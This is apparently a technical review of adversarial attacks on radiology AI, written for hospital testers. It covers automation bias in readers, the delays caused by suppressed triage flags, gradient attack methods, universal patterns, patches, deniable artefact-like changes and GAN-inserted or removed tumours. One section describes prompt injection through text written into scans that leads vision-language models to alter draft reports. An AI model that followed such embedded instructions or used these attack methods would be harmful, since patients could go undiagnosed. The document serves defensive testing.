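Two experiments from 2023 showed that radiologists using AI are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output over contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast imaging, with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very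 experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These are the most striking numbers in the literature, but the readers always saw a suggestion, so the comparison does not separate errors the advice caused from errors they would have made alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical narrative review, warns against applying the figures directly to clinical practice because the AI was simulated.

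In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once unaided and three times with sham AI results, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. The researchers analysed five readers and excluded a sixth who doubted the cover story. The sham results were wrong on 12 X-rays, with four cancers labelled normal and eight healthy chests labelled abnormal.

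| What the radiologists saw | Missed cancers, when the AI result was a false "normal" | Needless follow-up, when it was a false "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, which they believed the patient's file would keep | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, which they believed the researchers would delete | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

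With five readers and four cancers, each condition had only 20 readings, and the 95% confidence interval around the 33.0% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. But the experiment resembles an attack more closely than most experiments do, because the researchers chose which results to falsify and the readers had nearly always spotted these cancers unaided. Software that isn't under attack tends to miss cancers that people also find difficult, whereas an attacker can make a model miss an obvious one.

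Newer work tests readers on the natural errors of commercial software. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then again with AI six weeks later. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that their fixation rate on these images fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers attributing the missed lesions to reduced search. That is plausible, but a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain the whole loss.

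A second eye-tracking study shows that readers may search less even when AI helps them overall. According to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*, AI raised readers' area under the curve, a measure of how well they separated cancer from healthy tissue, from 0.93 to 0.97. But the share of the breast they looked at directly fell from 11.1% to 9.5%. A hospital could therefore gain accuracy on ordinary scans while its readers become more dependent on the model to find suspicious areas.

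The evidence on false alarms conflicts. Bernstein and colleagues found that they increased needless follow-up, whereas Taib and colleagues found that the share of healthy mammograms readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39% when they saw the AI's false marks. The way the results were displayed may explain the difference. Bernstein's readers saw only the label "Abnormal", while Taib's saw suspicion scores from 0 to 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of ten readers wrongly flagged it unaided, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them despite the marks. Testers should record the score and how it is displayed, as well as whether the label changes, because an attack that raises a score from 5 to 35 may not alarm readers.

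Experience seems to protect against false alarms in particular. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, showed nine radiologists 20 MR scans of brain arteries, half of them with at least one false aneurysm mark. Inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at 63.3% of the falsely marked sites without AI, but at only 23.3% with it. With AI, they also recommended 21 follow-up MRIs instead of nine, though the number of invasive angiograms they recommended did not rise. Very experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at 63.3% of these sites both with and without AI. But two participants said that, for legal reasons, they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they did not believe.

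Having radiologists reach a decision before they see the AI's advice may not help much. In a 2026 experiment that AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues gave six breast radiologists AI advice on 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of it by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct decision to match it in 33.9%. Heatmaps of the areas that influenced the model roughly halved both rates, but they may not help as much in a real attack. The researchers altered the advice and not the image, so the heatmaps presumably still showed what the model had found in the original scan. In a real attack, the software would calculate the heatmaps from the altered scan.

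Some results are more reassuring. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times and were right 76 times. However, this count leaves out every case in which the majority accepted an AI error. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two of 65 radiologists said they trusted the tool when it contradicted their first impression. But they also complained about its false alarms, and a tool with a better reputation would probably be more persuasive.

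### Putting a number on the missed correction

These experiments concern the last term of the harm calculation, the probability that nobody corrects a wrong output, but they do not all measure the same thing. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a strict measure, the rate at which wrong output overturns an initially correct judgement. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* instead counts every answer that matches the wrong suggestion, including mistakes the reader would have made anyway.

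When the AI misses a disease, a tester needs to know how often radiologists also miss it and how often they would miss it without AI. Taib's readers missed 61% of the cancers that the AI missed, compared with 29% unaided, so the wrong output accounts for about 32 percentage points. For Bernstein's easier cancers, readers missed 33.0% in the worst condition and 2.7% unaided, a difference of about 30 points. If an attack makes a model miss 90% of the cancers in altered scans, and radiologists fail to correct a third of those errors, they will miss roughly 30% of the cancers in those scans. This is an illustration, not a forecast. Both experiments had far more AI errors than a hospital would normally see. Radiologists who rarely see the software make mistakes may trust it more, but they may also take more care when the patient is real.

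### What a suppressed flag costs in the queue

A queue model with two priority classes gives a rough estimate of the delay when an attacker hides an urgent finding from triage software. Suppose that, on average, 5 scans arrive each hour and one radiologist can read 6. The software flags 10% of scans as urgent, and these go ahead of the others but do not interrupt a reading in progress. Arrivals are random, and reading times follow an exponential distribution.

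Write μ for the reading rate and λ for the arrival rate. The radiologist is busy for a fraction ρ = λ/μ = 5/6 of the time, of which flagged scans take up ρ₁ = 0.5/6 = 1/12. A new scan finds the radiologist busy with probability ρ. With exponential reading times, the expected time left in a reading is always 10 minutes, however long it has already lasted. The average wait for the current reading to finish is therefore

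$$W_0 = \frac{\rho}{\mu} = \frac{5}{6} \times 10 \approx 8.3 \text{ minutes}$$

A flagged scan also waits for the flagged scans already ahead of it. On average there are λ₁W₁ of them, where λ₁ is the arrival rate of flagged scans, and they take ρ₁W₁ to read:

$$W_1 = W_0 + \rho_1 W_1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad W_1 = \frac{W_0}{1-\rho_1} \approx 9 \text{ minutes}$$

An unflagged scan waits for everything ahead of it, and for any flagged scans that arrive in the meantime. With ρ₂ = ρ − ρ₁ for the unflagged share of the work,

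$$W_2 = W_0 + \rho_1 W_1 + \rho_2 W_2 + \rho_1 W_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad W_2 = \frac{W_1}{1-\rho} \approx 55 \text{ minutes}$$

Suppressing one flag moves a patient from the first wait to the second, at a cost of about 45 minutes. The cost depends heavily on how busy the department is:

| Setting | Flagged wait (min) | Unflagged wait (min) | Cost of one suppressed flag (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 scans an hour, 10% flagged | 9 | 55 | 45 |
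| 5 an hour, 50% flagged | 14 | 86 | 71 |
| 3 an hour, 10% flagged | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| 5 an hour, 10% flagged, radiologist interrupts other readings | 1 | 55 | 55 |

(The costs come from the unrounded waits.)

An attacker could also flood the queue with false flags, as in the second row, but this would lengthen the wait for genuinely urgent scans by only about 5 minutes and require altering two scans every hour. Suppressing a flag takes one altered scan and delays that patient nine times as long. However, false flags make a suppressed flag more harmful, because they raise the wait for unflagged scans to 86 minutes.

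Without triage software, everyone in the busy department would wait 50 minutes. The attacked patient waits only about 5 minutes longer than that, but 45 minutes longer than if the software had worked. A test report should state which comparison it uses.

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration have built a more detailed model. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, assume that radiologists interrupt other readings for flagged scans, as in the last row of the table, and add a class of emergencies that doctors ask to have read at once. They calculate the average wait for patients with the disease as

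$$W_D = \text{Se} \times W_{+} + (1-\text{Se}) \times W_{-}$$

where Se is the software's sensitivity and the other terms are the waits for flagged and unflagged scans. With the waits of 9 and 55 minutes above and a sensitivity of 95%, the average is about 11 minutes. An attack on a single patient would barely move it, so a hospital that monitors average waiting times would not notice.

With one radiologist busy 80% of the time, Thompson and colleagues estimate that typical software saves each diseased patient about 36 minutes. (They also report a saving of about an hour at this workload, but that can't be right for their ten-minute readings, because the average wait without the software is only 40 minutes.) They link such savings to outcomes through a meta-analysis of strokes caused by a blocked large artery, in which 3.9% of patients had less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that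 treatment came. If the effect is linear, treatment 45 minutes sooner would mean less disability for about 12 patients in 100. This extrapolation holds only if a late reading delays treatment by the same amount. Many stroke patients arrive as known emergencies, and in the FDA model their scans are read first whatever the software's output. A suppressed flag is therefore most dangerous for patients whose doctors do not yet suspect anything urgent.

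Software that shortens the average wait can still lengthen the longest one. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* reports a simulation in which software cut the mean reporting time for a collapsed lung from 80 to 36 minutes. But the longest time rose from 890 to 1,178 minutes because scans that the software missed went to the back of the queue. An attacker could send a chosen patient's scan there by making the software miss it.

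An attacker who defeats AI triage could take away the time it saves, which varies widely between departments. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) found that the savings depended on the radiologists' workflow, consistent with a queueing model. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites a deployment in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 to 19 minutes, and a stroke tool that led to treatment 23 minutes earlier.

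For slower diseases, a delayed report may make no difference. Woznitza and colleagues switched AI prioritisation of chest X-rays on and off on random days. Prioritisation reduced the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34, but patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan either way, and cancer treatment started no sooner. An attacker who altered X-rays to suppress the AI's flags would have delayed reports by about half a day, probably without delaying treatment. The altered X-rays could still do harm by leading the reader to judge the chest normal.

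### Which errors to count for each use

When the model is a second reader, an attack can lead the radiologist to drop a correct finding, as in the reader experiments, or stop the model from catching something the radiologist has overlooked. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* indicates the size of the second harm. Among 176 brain bleeds in 3,902 examinations, the first radiologist missed 24 that at least one of three algorithms flagged. A second radiologist found 16 of these. An attack that suppressed all three algorithms' flags would therefore have lost up to 24 detections where one person reads each scan, but only eight where two do. Testers should count the attacked scans on which the model's output changes from disease to "healthy", and report separately those showing disease that radiologists tend to miss unaided.

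Some hospitals may have the model read first and a person check it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that, after a wrong first reading, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from AI rather than a colleague. Despite this greater scepticism towards AI, overall final accuracy was lower when AI read first (80.8%) than when a colleague did (85.0%).

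For triage, the main measure is the number of urgent scans that lose their flag. The tester can convert this number into minutes of delay using the hospital's own arrival and reading rates, and should simulate the queue at its busiest hours as well as on average. A missing flag may also make radiologists less thorough if they can see the triage result while they read. If a "normal" result removes the scan from the queue altogether, the model is doing more than triage.

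When a model issues reports alone, no radiologist can correct it, so every diseased scan that an attack causes it to label "healthy" counts as a missed diagnosis unless symptoms or another test bring the patient back. The tester should therefore set the probability of no correction at the time of reading to 1, rather than use a lower value from the reader experiments. The tester should also treat even a low attack success rate on serious disease as a reason not to remove the human reader.

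## Which changes to a scan to test

When a radiologist reads every scan, the harm an attack can do depends on what the altered scan still shows. Faint noise can make a model label a glioma scan "no tumour" while the tumour stays visible, so a careful reader can overrule the model. If the attacker has replaced the tumour with healthy-looking tissue, the reader can't see it either. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) likewise separates attacks that preserve an image's content from manipulations that change it.

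A tester should score changes that add noise to a scan separately from changes that alter the anatomy it shows. The correct label for a noisy glioma scan is still "glioma". But if someone has erased the tumour from the scan, a model that finds no tumour has read the file correctly, and improving the model would not help the patient.

### Small changes to every pixel

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced together with their linear account, calculates the gradient of the loss once. It then moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

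$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_w(x), y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient changes as much as one with a large gradient. Under an L2 budget, the attacker instead scales the whole gradient to length ε, so pixels that affect the output more change more.

For a linear classifier one step is enough, because the gradient of its score is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, and one long step can miss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore proposed the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes several short steps of size α and recalculates the gradient before each:

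$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_w(x_t), y)\big)\Big\}$$

The clip function brings back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or has left the valid range.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but starts from a random point inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several small images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out rare, more damaging perturbations. Their result is a good reason to make PGD the standard test, but a model that withstands it may still have weaknesses.

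Researchers use the names PGD and BIM loosely. For example, Bortsova and colleagues give a formula for PGD but don't mention a random start, and without one the method would be BIM. The difference may be small in practice. Darzi and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same or nearly the same results on medical images when they took the same number of steps.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total of past gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM, updates this total, g, and then moves each pixel according to its sign:

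$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x\, \ell(f_w(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x\, \ell(f_w(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over. Dividing each step's gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, stops one step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total.

To compare the methods, take one pixel with a value of 0.400 on a scale of 0 to 1, a budget of 0.010 and two steps of 0.005. Suppose brightening this pixel raises the loss at first, with a normalised gradient of +0.0003. By the second step, all the other pixels have changed too, and this pixel's gradient is −0.0001. Assume the same gradients for every method, a random start of 0.407 for PGD, and μ = 1.

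| Method | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step of 0.010) | 0.400 | 0.410 | – |
| BIM | 0.400 | 0.405 | 0.400 |
| PGD | 0.407 | 0.410, clipped from 0.412 | 0.405 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.400 | 0.405 | 0.410 |

When the gradient changes sign, BIM reverses direction and returns to the starting value. MI-FGSM adds the two gradients, gets +0.0002, and keeps increasing the value. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that an attack with steps of ε divided by the number of steps can leave the budget only if it starts away from the original image. Only PGD starts that way here, so only PGD needs clipping.

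Momentum matters most when the attacker's weights differ from the victim's. Dong and colleagues altered everyday photographs to fool one network, Inception v3. FGSM succeeded 72.3% of the time on that network, and BIM and MI-FGSM both succeeded 100% of the time. On Inception v4, a related network that the attack had not used, the rates were 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for BIM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM. They attribute BIM's low rate there to fitting its changes too closely to one network. In the threat model, Hospital A holds Hospital B's exact weights, so PGD is the natural choice. For a hospital in a FedBN federation, where weights differ between hospitals, MI-FGSM is also worth testing. An attacker may also start from noise saved during earlier training rounds.

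Saving the altered scan can push a pixel's change over the budget, because each value is rounded to a whole grey level. In an 8-bit image, the pixel in the example starts at level 102, and its altered value of 0.410 falls between levels 104 and 105. Rounding up changes the pixel by three levels, or about 0.012, which exceeds the budget. Kurakin and colleagues avoided this problem by working in whole grey levels and moving each pixel by one level per step.

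Kurakin and colleagues also devised the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the model reads correctly after a transformation. If 80 altered scans fool the model, and it reads 20 of them correctly after Hospital B's import software resizes them, the destruction rate is 25%. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered photographs and photographed the prints with a phone. A large fraction still fooled the model, so a tester should measure the effect of importing a scan rather than assume that importing removes the perturbation.

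### Choosing the wrong label

The formulas above are for untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label. For a targeted attack, the tester puts the desired label into the loss and moves the pixels so that this loss falls:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_t - \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_w(x_t), y_{\text{target}})\big)\Big\}$$

Kurakin and colleagues wanted targeted attacks because untargeted ones often produced trivial mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. The equivalent in the brain MRI classifier is labelling a glioma as a meningioma, another type of tumour. This counts as a success in an untargeted test, although the model has still reported a tumour. In a test for missed tumours, the attack has to target the "no tumour" label. In a test for insurance fraud, it has to start from healthy scans and target a tumour label.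 With only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, since there is only one wrong answer.

Models that do not produce labels need a different target. For triage software, the tester changes the scan until its urgency score falls below the threshold for flagging. For a model that outlines tumours, the target is a whole outline, such as an empty one.

### What a person would see

A budget that hides a perturbation in one kind of scan may not hide it in another. Bortsova and colleagues scaled pixel values from −1 to 1 and tested budgets from 0.01 to 0.06 on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. At 0.02, or 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1, they could see a subtle change in the X-rays but almost none in the other two. They compared each altered image directly with the original, which makes noise easier to spot than in a clinic, where the radiologist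 has only the altered scan. However, the judges were the study's first authors, not practising radiologists at work.

Fime and colleagues used an automatic measure instead, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They treated a score of at least 0.85 as imperceptible:

| Budget | Abdominal CT | Bowel tissue | Kidney cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
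| 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

By the study's own standard, the strongest attacks (0.05) were visible on all three types of image. Results at that strength apply when only the model receives the altered copy, not when a radiologist also reads it. The threshold of 0.85 is a convention, and a score averaged over a whole image can hide a visible patch of noise next to a lesion.

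Radiologists also change the contrast while they read. In the earlier CT example, a budget of 0.01 came to 4 Hounsfield units. A typical brain setting spreads about 80 units over the whole grey scale, so the same 4 units take up a twentieth of the range from black to white. Ordinary CT noise may still hide this change, but a tester should look at the altered scan in every display setting the radiologist would use.

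Large budgets may also damage the image enough to cause errors even when the perturbation's direction isn't carefully chosen. Bortsova and colleagues checked for this by randomly shuffling each perturbation's values among the pixels, which keeps the amount of noise but destroys the pattern. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing. On retinal images at the 0.02 budget, an FGSM perturbation built on a substitute model cut the AUC from 0.86 to 0.44, while the shuffled version left it at 0.85. At 0.06, the shuffled noise alone lowered it to 0.73. Every test should include this control, since it takes little extra work.

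### One pattern for many scans

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a model misread many different images. The attacker works it out in advance on scans they already have and later adds it to a new patient's scan without further calculation. For N glioma scans, the attacker looks for the pattern δ that turns the largest share of them into "no tumour":

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_w(x_i + \delta) = \text{no tumour}\big]$$

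The linear classifier shows why such patterns can exist. Its best perturbation depends on the signs of the weights, not on the scan, so one pattern lowers every patient's score by the same amount. A deep network's gradients differ between scans, but one pattern can still work on many scans if the gradients agree at enough pixels.

Hirano, Minagawa and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested classifiers for skin cancer, diabetic retinopathy and pneumonia. Attacks using almost imperceptible patterns succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether or not they targeted a particular label.

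At the same budget, a universal pattern cannot do better on a given scan than the best perturbation made for that scan. But the attacker can prepare it without seeing the patient's scan, and malicious software could add it to scans as they pass through. This suits an attacker who wants to cause many errors, such as a saboteur flooding a triage queue with false flags. To test this attack, Hospital A should build the pattern on one group of patients and measure its effect on another. Using the same patients for both would make the attack look more effective than it is, as would assuming that every head lies in the same position in the image.

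### Are medical images easier to attack?

The evidence that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs is weaker than the number of papers making this claim suggests. If the claim is true, robustness figures from research on photographs would understate the danger to hospitals.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues attacked classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, collapsed lungs and melanoma. White-box PGD reduced their accuracy to zero, from 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% respectively. The researchers argue that medicine is unusually exposed because of the money at stake and its working practices. Hospitals take images in standard positions, developers reuse a few well-known networks, and specialists often disagree about borderline cases, so an attacker who chooses such cases is hard to catch. The experiments did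 not include non-medical photographs for comparison.

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) tested projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks on three medical imaging tasks. Changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range reduced the models' accuracy to less than 1%. They wrote that attacks on everyday photographs often need a limit above 8/255.

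But the two figures are not comparable. Ma and colleagues took the second from earlier work on targeted attacks, which must produce one particular label, often out of a thousand. Their own attacks could produce any wrong label, and there were only two labels. They cite a graph by Kurakin and colleagues, apparently the one in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. The smallest budget on that graph is 2/255, so it has no results for photographs at 1/255. At 2/255, the one-step method had already halved the accuracy.

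One of the medical models, Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray classifier, was also poor before any attack. Its accuracy was 94.0% but its AUC was only 0.61, whereas Finlayson and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.94 on a similar task with the same public data. A model with these figures may be giving nearly every scan the more common label, so its failure under attack is weak evidence of how an attack would affect a model that can recognise a collapsed lung.

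Ma and colleagues also offer an explanation that does not rely on the borrowed figure. They plotted the loss around several example images and found that it rose much more steeply around the medical ones. They attribute this mainly to networks that are too large for simple medical tasks. That is plausible, but it would mean that the steep rise comes mainly from the choice of network, and a hospital could choose a smaller one.

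Bortsova and colleagues' results also suggest that pre-training can greatly affect a model's vulnerability to attack, and that the effect differs between types of medical image. When both the victim's network and the attacker's substitute had been pre-trained on everyday photographs, an attack reduced the AUC on retinal images from 0.94 to 0.00, compared with a drop from 0.86 to 0.44 when neither had. On lymph-node images, attacks did more damage to models without this pre-training.

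Later papers repeat the claim but don't settle it. Darzi and colleagues made it in 2023 for reasons close to Ma's, and *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) cites Ma's comparison as a finding. A fair test would train the same network on medical images and on photographs, with the same number of labels and similar clean accuracy, then record the smallest budget that fools each model on each image. Until such results exist, a tester has no good reason to adjust figures from photographs up or down, and should measure the hospital's own model.

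Ma's paper reports successful attacks with a change of 0.3/255, less than a third of a grey level. In an 8-bit file, a change that small disappears when the software rounds each pixel. CT and many X-ray files store finer steps, so the attack may survive there, but only a test on the saved file can confirm it.

### Patches and false scanner artefacts

An adversarial patch changes a limited area as much as the attacker likes and leaves the rest of the image alone. Finlayson and colleagues trained patches to work wherever they landed. With A as the operation that places patch p on scan x at location L after a rotation and resizing T, the attacker solves

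$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,L,T}\big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid A(p, x, L, T)\big)\big]$$

The average over many scans and positions makes the patch universal. As a control, the researchers pasted in parts made from real images that the model had assigned most confidently to the target label. The table gives the models' accuracy when the attacker had only a substitute model:

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
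|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD noise | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

On skin images, the patch did far more damage than the noise. The control shows that covering part of the picture explains only a little of the patch's effect, although this alone lowered the score on skin images by 20 points.

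A radiologist would notice a patch of this kind at once. It is mainly dangerous when software reads the scan without a person checking it, as an insurer's automatic check might, or when the attacker alters only the copy that goes to the model. Finlayson and colleagues also point out that somebody could attach a patch to a camera lens. The original file would then contain the patch, so comparing the file with a stored original would not reveal it.

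Changes that imitate scanner artefacts are harder to recognise as an attack. In MRI, uneven sensitivity of the receiving coils often makes one side of an image brighter than the other. A tester can imitate this by multiplying each pixel by a smooth field b that varies slowly with position u:

$$x'(u) = b(u)\,x(u), \qquad 0.95 \le b(u) \le 1.05$$

A pixel of 0.60 can rise to 0.63 under this rule. That change of 0.03 is three times the budget of 0.01, but the image may look more natural than one with 0.01 of noise because neighbouring pixels change together. A per-pixel budget is therefore a poor guide to what people notice here. The tester should instead limit the field to variations found in the hospital's own scans.

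Six or ten numbers may be enough to describe a smooth change in brightness across a scan. The attacker can adjust these numbers by following the model's gradient or, without access to its weights, by trying values and watching its output. Many MRI pipelines correct uneven brightness before the model processes the scan, so the test must include this correction. Other changes to test are blur, motion ghosts and shifts in contrast. For each type of change, the tester should compare the worst artefact the search finds with random ones of the same strength. If random artefacts cause nearly as many errors, the model has an ordinary quality problem that will affect patients even without an attacker.

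Changes that look like scanner artefacts give an attacker deniability. A radiologist who notices the shading will probably blame the scanner, and nobody will be surprised if a model draws a tumour's outline too small on a poor image. Fime and colleagues describe the noise that PGD adds to CT images as resembling scanner artefacts, but the resemblance is a by-product of the attack, and they did not ask radiologists whether it was convincing.

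### Instructions written into the image

Some newer models take both images and text as input and respond in sentences, for example by drafting a report. These models can also read words that appear in the image. If those words are an instruction, the model may follow them as though the doctor had typed them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann et al., 2025) tested 594 such attacks on four general-purpose commercial models. All four were susceptible, and some of the embedded text was hard for a person to see. Developers have replaced these 2024 models several times since, so the results show the type of weakness but not how common it is now. Anyone testing a report-drafting model has to repeat the experiment on the exact version in use.

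This attack doesn't require the model's weights or gradients. The attacker only needs to know that the model can read text, so federated training gives them little help. An ordinary classifier that outputs one of four labels cannot follow instructions. Fime and colleagues' models don't follow instructions either, but they compare an image with short text descriptions of each class, so words written on the image might still make it match the wrong description more closely.

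Scans contain legitimate text, such as a letter marking the patient's left side, so deleting every image that contains text would be impractical. A tester can add harmless text as a control, then text that conflicts with the finding, then an instruction, all at the same size and contrast. The test should also vary how visible the text is and include any other written material the model receives with the scan. If only the instruction changes the report, the model is following it. A radiologist who reads the full scan can still find the lesion, so the greater risk is that the radiologist takes a quick look and signs a fluent draft report that omits it.

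### Adding and removing anatomy

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known experiment with false anatomy. The researchers used generative adversarial networks, which pair a network that produces images with one that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Using a public collection of 888 CT scans, they trained one pair to add lung nodules and another to remove them. The software redraws a small cube of tissue so that it fits the surrounding anatomy.

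Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience first read 80 complete scans without knowing that any were false. They spent about ten minutes on each. Counting by patient gives these results:

| Scans | Number | What the three radiologists reported |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, healthy | 10 | No cancer in 30 of 30 readings |
| Unaltered, with cancer | 10 | Cancer in 29 of 30 readings |
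| Cancer added | 30 | Cancer in 89 of 90 readings |
| Cancer removed | 30 | No cancer in 81 of 90 readings |

The radiologists agreed that a third of the added cancers called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. A prize-winning cancer detection model did no better than the radiologists. It reported every added cancer and missed the removed ones in 26 of 30 patients.

The paper's headline success rates are 99.2% for adding cancer and 95.8% for removing it. The 99.2% matches the table only if the model is counted as a fourth reader alongside the radiologists. The 95.8% is close to the share of removed nodules that the radiologists missed (174 of 183), but the removal success rate per patient was 90%. The per-patient rate matters more to a patient, since finding one remaining nodule may be enough to start an investigation.

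Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70% for added cancers but stayed at 90% for removed ones. The radiologists also judged some real cancers to be fake. A warning may therefore help against false alarms, but it does little for a patient whose tumour has been removed from the scan.

To check whether a simpler method would work, the researchers used software to paste real nodules into ten healthy scans. One radiologist, who knew about the tampering, identified all ten but also labelled three of ten genuine scans as fake. It is fairer to compare this result with the 70% success rate of the paper's own method in the second trial, when the readers were also looking for fakes, than with the near-perfect rate the paper uses. Even then, the generated nodules were clearly more convincing than the pasted ones.

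Three radiologists is a small sample, and three quarters of the scans in the first trial were altered, which is very different from normal practice. But carelessness is unlikely to explain the radiologists' results on the altered scans, because they read the unaltered ones almost perfectly.

In the mammogram study by Zhou and colleagues, generated changes to the images made a breast cancer model misdiagnose 69.1% of the cases it had originally read correctly. Five breast radiologists each recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images as false. They were asked to detect tampering, whereas Mirsky's radiologists were making a diagnosis in the first trial, so the two sets of figures measure different kinds of deception. Detection varied so widely between readers that a hospital can't rely on whichever radiologist is on duty to spot altered images.

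Bortsova and colleagues left generated anatomy out of their experiments because they considered it a less likely attack than small perturbations. Generating anatomy requires a large training set, and the results are hard to control. But Mirsky's work shows that by 2019 a public dataset was large enough to generate lung nodules, and image generators have improved greatly since. An attacker doesn't need the hospital's model to generate anatomy, although a copy would help them check that the altered scan fools the model.

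The chance that nobody corrects the error, the last term of the harm calculation, looks much higher for this kind of change. When a model missed a visible cancer, its wrong output added about 30 percentage points to the share that radiologists missed. In Mirsky's experiment, radiologists who received no wrong advice still reported no cancer in 90% of readings after the cancer was removed from the scan. A second radiologist who opens the same file is likely to make the same mistake. Only evidence from outside the file can correct it, such as an earlier scan, the original image, a new scan or the patient's symptoms.

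### A minimum set to test

The table describes each change in a scan that both the model and a radiologist read.

| Change | What the attacker needs | Would a radiologist notice? | Error it suits | Can human review help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise made for one scan (FGSM, BIM, PGD, MI-FGSM) | The victim's weights or similar ones, and the scan | Usually not at 0.01; possibly on X-rays | A missed tumour or urgent flag in a chosen patient | Yes, the disease is still visible |
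| Universal pattern | Weights and a collection of similar scans | Usually not at a small budget | Many errors, such as a flood of false flags | Yes |
| Patch | Weights or a substitute model | Yes | A false result from software that reads alone | Yes, if anyone looks |
| False scanner artefact | Weights, or many tries at the model | Yes, but as poor image quality | A wrong outline or a deniable miss | Usually, unless it hides the lesion |
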